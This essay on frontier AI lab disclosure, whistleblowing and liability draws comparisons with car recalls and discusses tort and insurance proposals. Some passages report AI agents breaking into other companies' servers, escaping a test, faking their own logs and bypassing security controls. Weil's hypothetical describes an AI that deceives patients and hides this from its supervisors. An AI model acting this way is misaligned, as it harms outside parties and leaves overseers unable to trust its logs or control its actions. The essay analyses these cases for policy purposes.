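By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had confirmed that three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had left, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they were involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The three then published a letter about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded on October 9.

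OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides, and Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's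 commitment to safety* (2026) gives the same outline.

Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. Outsiders would need to see what the three shared, what the rules said, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in confidentiality rules. Evaluators may see trade secrets and unfixed security holes, and a lab that can't control what information gets out will probably give fewer evaluators access.

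Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who deal with outside evaluators now know they can be fired for how they do it. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect such employees, because it covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR.

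Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company or mention the agreements themselves. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After journalists exposed the terms, Sam Altman apologized and OpenAI released former staff from them. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details, though confidentiality agreements make details hard to share.

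In an earlier dismissal of this kind, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers to get their comments. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, presented the details as Aschenbrenner's version.

### What can voluntary disclosure prove?

OpenAI announced in July that its own agents had broken into another company's servers, ABC News reports. California officials later said state law had not required OpenAI to report the incident. The company had little to gain commercially from telling customers that its agents had escaped from a test, so the announcement is evidence against the view that frontier labs withhold whatever embarrasses them.

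It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the victim of the attack could have gone public itself. Usually no one outside a lab sees a worrying internal test result. The disclosure of the faked logs is a better sign of openness, because outsiders would probably never have learned of them if OpenAI had not given METR access.

Unlike carmakers, a lab that relies on its models to do safety research may also miss a danger because a model did the work badly, which leaves the lab with nothing to disclose.

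Nobody can judge how open a company is from its disclosures alone. Suppose one lab finds ten serious problems and publishes eight, while another finds forty and also publishes eight. From outside, they look equally candid. A third lab that barely tests its models, finds two problems and publishes both will seem the safest, though it may be the most dangerous. Someone independent would have to see the unpublished problems to tell the three apart.

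Information that has emerged since July suggests that the first disclosure was far from complete. Mission Local cites Reuters reporting that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. On September 30, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models, including cases in which a model had bypassed security controls. OpenAI may have needed the summer to find these cases, so the later dates don't prove that it withheld them. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorized access by their own models.

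The major developers have since promised the White House more internal oversight and independent audits. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that reassuring people about safety was "also in our self-interest", but the framework is nonbinding, so a company can stop disclosing safety information when disclosure no longer serves its interests.

### The five failures at frontier labs

The car cases involved five kinds of disclosure failure: failing to look for evidence, failing to connect it, narrowing a recall, altering data and delaying a report. Frontier labs rarely recall anything, so for them "narrowing" means limiting what an investigation or an admission covers.

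| Failure | At frontier labs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Not looking** | Documented | OpenAI had no specific test for excessive flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| **Not connecting** | Documented | Testers' unease about a flattering GPT-4o update did not stop its launch |
| **Narrowing** | Documented, but openly | OpenAI confined its investigators to 18 days and ruled out questions about its own response |
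| **Altering data** | Unlikely by staff | No known case, though AI agents faked their own logs |
| **Delaying** | Plausible | OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May and disclosed the hack in July |

None of the documented cases amounts to fraud. OpenAI lacked a test for flattery, whereas Takata halted audits it already had. The limits on METR's inquiry are much less serious than Toyota's decision to recall floor mats instead of cars, because METR's readers could see what it had not examined.

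Delay is the hardest to judge. Waiting until July would look a lot like GM's conduct in 2012 if OpenAI's staff understood in May that agents were breaking into other people's systems, but more like GM's in 2005 if they saw only odd traffic in a log. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Mission Local that the company seems to have had red flags and "continued business as usual", but he called what it knew, and when, an open question, which Bonta's subpoena could answer.

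Staff are unlikely to falsify data outright, partly because outside researchers can rerun many safety tests on a released model and catch it. Honda could have run its own tests on Takata's inflators but apparently didn't for years. A false claim about a model that the lab uses only internally would be much harder to catch. The faked logs also mean that an honest lab could unknowingly pass on false data.

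### Can a model be recalled?

Cruise recalled 950 cars after the San Francisco crash by updating their software, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. Recalls that require replacing a part, such as Takata's airbags, can take years, but a lab that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once.

A lab can also easily fix a hosted model without telling anyone what was wrong, much as DeGiorgio changed GM's ignition switch but kept the old part number. A car recall, by contrast, notifies owners, so people who have already had an accident can learn what may have caused it. If the lab withdraws the defective version, former users can't go back and test it, whereas engineers were able to find GM's weak switches in a salvage yard years later.

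Once a developer publishes a model's weights, both researchers and criminals can study a defective version for as long as they like. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch, doesn't know who has copies, and can't stop people from removing the safeguards. People who downloaded Meta's old models, for example, can keep running them whatever Meta later discovers about them.

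It is also hard to know when a recall is due, because nobody counts injuries from AI the way NHTSA counts road deaths. The agency has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975, which let Schwartz compare the Pinto with other small cars by deaths per million cars on the road. Public databases of AI incidents consist mostly of news reports, so they miss incidents that journalists don't cover. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them died, or whether ChatGPT made their deaths more or less likely. California's yearly summaries probably won't either, because a suicide after talking to a chatbot doesn't normally count as a critical safety incident.

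## Would heavier liability make frontier labs safer?

Heavier liability would probably make frontier labs more careful about harms that victims can prove and a lab can pay for. It would do less to prevent catastrophes, unless lawmakers also changed how courts set damages or who has to pay them. Researchers have struggled to show that damages made even ordinary products safer, though there is somewhat better evidence that lawsuits expose hidden defects.

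### Did lawsuits make products safer?

Deaths on American roads fell from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008, according to a 2012 review by Viscusi. Most of that fall came before the 1960s, when courts made it much easier to sue manufacturers. The law professor George Priest also found no matching rise in accidents when liability costs surged in the mid-1980s.

Comparing states is a better test. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied states that limited lawsuits between 1981 and 2000, for example by capping damages for pain and suffering, and estimated that the reforms together prevented 24,000 accidental deaths. Viscusi concludes that cutting liability costs makes people safer, but Rubin and Shepherd's study left out motor vehicle deaths, and states that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Viscusi also extended his comparison of states with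 and without punitive damages to risks such as fatal medical mishaps, and again found no significant deterrent effect.

Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore also compared companies' liability costs, as a share of sales, with their research and new products. Low and moderate costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. If that pattern holds for AI, some liability would encourage labs to develop safer models, but too much would discourage them from releasing models at all.

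In a 2010 article, "The Uneasy Case for Product Liability", Polinsky and Shavell argued that lawsuits over widely sold products may do more harm than good, because customers and regulators already push manufacturers to be safe, and every dollar a victim receives comes with roughly another dollar in legal and administrative costs. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that the evidence fell far short of supporting such a broad conclusion. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for frontier labs in any case, because no American regulator supervises them as NHTSA supervises carmakers, and many of the people a model could hurt are not its developer's customers.

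### Damages or publicity?

A lawsuit costs a company money and publicizes what it did. Share prices give a rough idea of which matters more. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported in 1985 that shareholders lost far more from car and drug recalls than the recalls themselves cost. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected errors in the car data and found little evidence of significant shareholder losses. Even a clear fall in share price would not isolate the effect of publicity, because investors who read about a recall also expect lawsuits.

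Studies of corporate lawbreaking better separate the effect of legal penalties from that of lost reputation. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in 1993 that damage to reputation accounted for most of what companies lost when accused of fraud, and legal penalties for little. But when they and Eric Wehrly studied environmental violations in 2005, companies' value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation explained almost none of the loss. Customers avoid a company that might cheat them, but they have less reason to avoid one that pollutes somebody else's river. If a criminal uses a model to help shut down a hospital, most of the lab's customers will be unharmed, so damages and fines probably matter more in that case than when a carmaker sells a faulty car.

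Lawsuits also uncover defects. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examined recalls that followed lawsuits, including those for GM's ignition switch and Takata's airbags. These recalls were on average four times as large as other recalls, and the vast majority involved more dangerous defects, according to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue.

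Lawyers prefer to take cases involving big, dangerous defects, so the fourfold difference doesn't prove that lawsuits made the recalls larger. Individual cases are more convincing. In the GM case, the Georgia family's lawyer had switches X-rayed and exposed a part change that GM's investigators had missed for years. Few lawyers would pay for such work without the prospect of damages, so capping damages would also reduce what the public learns.

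### One precaution under five rules

In the expected-liability model, a $2 billion precaution halves a lab's 0.2% yearly chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The precaution is worth $5 billion a year to society, but a lab worth $1.75 trillion declines it under ordinary liability, which makes it a useful test of the proposals for AI.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the lab each year | Main gap left open |
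|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, paid half the time | $875 million | Harm nobody can prove, and harm above the lab's worth |
| Strict liability | At most $1.75 billion | Harm above the lab's worth |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to $5 billion | Catastrophes that come without warning |
| Shared residual liability | $5 billion, if five labs all adopt the precaution | Harm above the industry's worth |
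| $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $20 million in lower premiums | Nearly all the harm from a catastrophe |

### Charging for near misses

A court can't collect damages from a company that a catastrophe has already bankrupted. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes charging for the risk earlier. When a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, the jury would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster.

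In his example, an AI system is recruiting patients to test a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives some people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

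The lab's expected payment is the full $2 billion only if a near miss is certain. If the near miss has a one in ten chance, the expected payment falls to $200 million, and the jury would have to award $20 billion to bring it back to $2 billion. At one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which is more than the lab is worth, so the lab would again be judgment-proof. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his scheme fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by a warning.

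Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets each victim's punitive award at

N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that the company could never pay for. C_P is the victim's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total ordinary damages the company could expect to cause. If C_T is based on what the company could expect beforehand, the formula corrects for rare near misses. Weil also suggests basing C_T on the harm the system actually did, which would lose that correction.

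E_P measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average for all injuries. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. Weil needs this ratio because a lab could train small, embarrassing deceptions out of its models without making them any less dangerous. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that liability could give labs a strong incentive to eliminate these warning signs while leaving most of the danger in place.

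The hardest part is estimating N. Weil imagines a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. The Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, so eight billion deaths come to about $114 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $114 billion. A jury that believed the chance was one in 100,000 would award ten times as much, and it would have no experience to help it judge which figure was right. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation, but a mistaken award could destroy a company, while officials who misjudge the risk can revise their rule.

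Existing law is also an obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and $2 billion is 200 times the patients' compensation. At nine to one, near the limit the Supreme Court has suggested, the patients would get $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5 percent of the amount Weil calculates. A state could drop the requirement of malice, but not the limit on ratios, which comes from the Constitution. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would help pay for safety research, which labs underfund.

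### Would strict liability suppress useful models?

Weil wants strict liability as well. He argues that negligence only makes labs adopt established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A lab that pays for every harm has a reason to look for better methods. He also argues that negligence doesn't make a lab liable when its model misbehaves in a way that no known precaution would have prevented.

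Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan has not found a case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent, and expects juries would react badly if one did.

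His main objection, which his example of safe medicine doses also illustrates, is that strict liability would make labs hold back useful abilities. A developer would have to pay if its model taught programming so well that a beginner could hack into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet, or if a patient died after the model suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, reports the law scholar Kevin Frazier's related worry that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers.

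Viscusi's experiment with state judges suggests that new technology gets especially harsh treatment. He asked them which of two drugs a company should sell. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the risk could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on the best estimate, 57 percent of the judges chose the old one, and some explained that a company gets less blame for a familiar hazard.

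In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for state legislatures that tries to avoid much of this problem by applying strict liability only to catastrophes. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers only developers of the largest general-purpose models, and voids contracts that make a developer's business customers cover its losses. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

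But the bill also counts harm that adds up over any 12-month period. A medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly contribute to 100 deaths in a year while preventing many more, so the threshold may not protect useful models as well as it seems to.

The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would settle the dispute over whether a model is a product. It would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a lab could not produce them, the court could assume the records would have hurt the lab's case. These rules would counter the incentive to keep few records.

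Both bills would make it easier for victims to win, but neither would increase what a lab can pay them. The bills would have the most effect on a rich lab that caused between $1 billion and $1.75 trillion of harm. Strict liability may also reveal less information, because a lawyer who needn't prove carelessness has less reason to search a lab's internal messages. Ramakrishnan notes, however, that lawyers suing OpenAI already allege rushed testing, since evidence of wrongdoing tends to raise awards.

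### Making rivals pay

If the responsible lab went bankrupt, Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever it couldn't. American insurers already back one another's policies in a similar way. Each lab's share would depend on its riskiness, judged by factors such as its computing power and AI revenue.

Suppose there are five labs, each worth $1.75 trillion and equally risky, and one causes $5 trillion of harm. It pays everything it has, and the other four split the remaining $3.25 trillion, or $812.5 billion each. Now suppose one lab develops the $2 billion precaution and the other four copy it. The developer saves $1.75 billion from its own lower risk, and from its rivals' lower risk it saves another

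4 × 0.1% × $812.5 billion = $3.25 billion

That comes to $5 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. Shared liability therefore gives labs a reason to prevent harm that exceeds what any one lab is worth, and to fund safety research that others can copy.

Labs might be more careless if others pay for their mistakes. Friedman answers that rivals would owe nothing until the responsible lab had spent everything it had. A lab already ignores any harm in excess of what it is worth, so making rivals pay would mostly move that cost from victims to competitors, who are better able to object.

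A harder problem is that labs would have to insure dangers they can't see. OpenAI doesn't know what xAI tests before a release, and xAI has good commercial reasons not to disclose this. Friedman expects labs to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. They might, but a reckless lab could refuse to cooperate, and a few dominant companies could use safety agreements to keep newcomers out. Even together, the five labs could not pay for a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic. Friedman concedes that his scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold the first lab liable.

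### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require labs to insure dangerous models, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A lab could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. This is attractive because the premium is due now, so even a manager who expects to leave before anything goes wrong would have to pay it. Somebody outside the company would also have to estimate the risk.

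Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance needs liability to work, because a company that will never have to pay for a harm has nothing to insure. The sums available are also small. If a lab bought $20 billion of cover, which Trout thinks is about the most one company could get, halving a 0.2% annual risk would cut a fair premium by $20 million a year, too little to have much effect on a $2 billion decision. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money from investors through catastrophe bonds. The lab would make regular payments to investors, who would lose their money if a defined disaster happened.

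For now, insurers are pulling back from covering AI damage. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude it from business policies. A requirement to carry AI liability insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer were willing to sell it.

Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, every operator in the country would owe up to roughly $160 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in all. The industry owes nothing above that total. By comparison, Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost roughly $190 billion.

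In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) see some promise in this model because a cap could reward labs that adopt rigorous safety standards. Weil thinks it would be a mistake for AI. He argues that regulators can make up for the weak financial incentive in nuclear power because they know how to make a reactor safe, but that no one could write equivalent rules for a very capable model. The arithmetic supports Weil. With a $16 billion cap, the $2 billion precaution would save our lab at most $16 million a year in damages, compared with $1.75 billion when the lab's whole worth is at stake.

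### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurers have tried to make a new technology safer before. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. The theory was that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance did not lead companies to improve their security. Insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers sent questionnaires instead of inspecting computers, so a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Most insurers set prices by revenue and industry, which gave customers little reason to improve.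 A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) says that when insurers supply lawyers after a cyberattack, those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court. This makes it hard for insurers to learn from their own claims.

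Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive. It credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, standard practice. Both accounts could be right, because insurers can spread precautions that experts already trust, but few such precautions exist for the worst AI risks.

The cyber comparison is a stronger argument against relying on insurers than against liability itself. The richest labs would pay for most of their own accidents, so they would gain from preventing them even without a discount on premiums. The comparison matters more for the businesses that use their models.

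### Paying extra for not looking

Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for a lab that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the earlier invented example of a model that does $1 billion of damage, a lab under strict liability expected to pay $200 million if it had not tested and $600 million if it had. Tripling the damages for a lab that did not test would remove its advantage:

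20% × $3 billion = $600 million

Under a negligence rule, a lab's expected bill was $160 million if it didn't test and $180 million if it tested and acted on the results, so adding 12.5 percent to the bill for not testing would make the two equal.

He suggests similar penalties for labs that don't hire independent outsiders to look for dangers. If a catastrophe followed, their directors and officers could be personally liable, which might influence executives who would otherwise leave the company to face the consequences. A lab could also pay more for omitting a safeguard that a comparable developer used. This rule would give labs a reason to match their more careful rivals, whereas their own 2025 policies let them weaken safeguards when a rival is careless.

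A victim still has to win in court to receive extra damages, and those damages don't increase what a bankrupt lab can pay. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough without independent checks on labs' testing before anyone is hurt. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour mandatory reporting, testing and audits, and van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one.

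A required audit can work even if victims can't prove their case or the lab can't pay damages. But auditors have to know what to look for, and a regulator has to act on what they find, which NHTSA often failed to do. Weil's objection that regulators can't write rules for unsolved problems is weaker against audits, because an auditor can report that a lab has no good answer to a danger even if the auditor doesn't have one.

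### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before auditors or lawyers do. Under a 2015 law, NHTSA can give a car-industry whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, when those penalties exceed $1 million. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, went to the agency in 2016 with evidence that the company was too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai dismissed him, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties totalling $210 million, of which they paid $81 million in cash. Kim received the maximum share, a little over $24 million.

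AI law has no real equivalent. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks but doesn't pay them. Even if it paid them 30 percent of the penalty, the most they could receive would be $300,000, because the maximum penalty is $1 million. That is not much to an engineer whose shares in a lab may be worth millions. The closest substitute is the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays 10 to 30 percent of large penalties for securities violations. Someone at Anthropic who proved that the company had misled investors about safety might qualify, but proving only that a model was dangerous to the public would not be enough.

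Larger whistleblower rewards would make employees more likely to reveal hidden evidence, and so make a lab more likely to pay for harm it causes. They could also tempt employees to take trivial complaints or real trade secrets to the government. Because the reward is a share of the penalty, an employee who reports that managers cancelled a safety test would receive nothing unless a law required the test.
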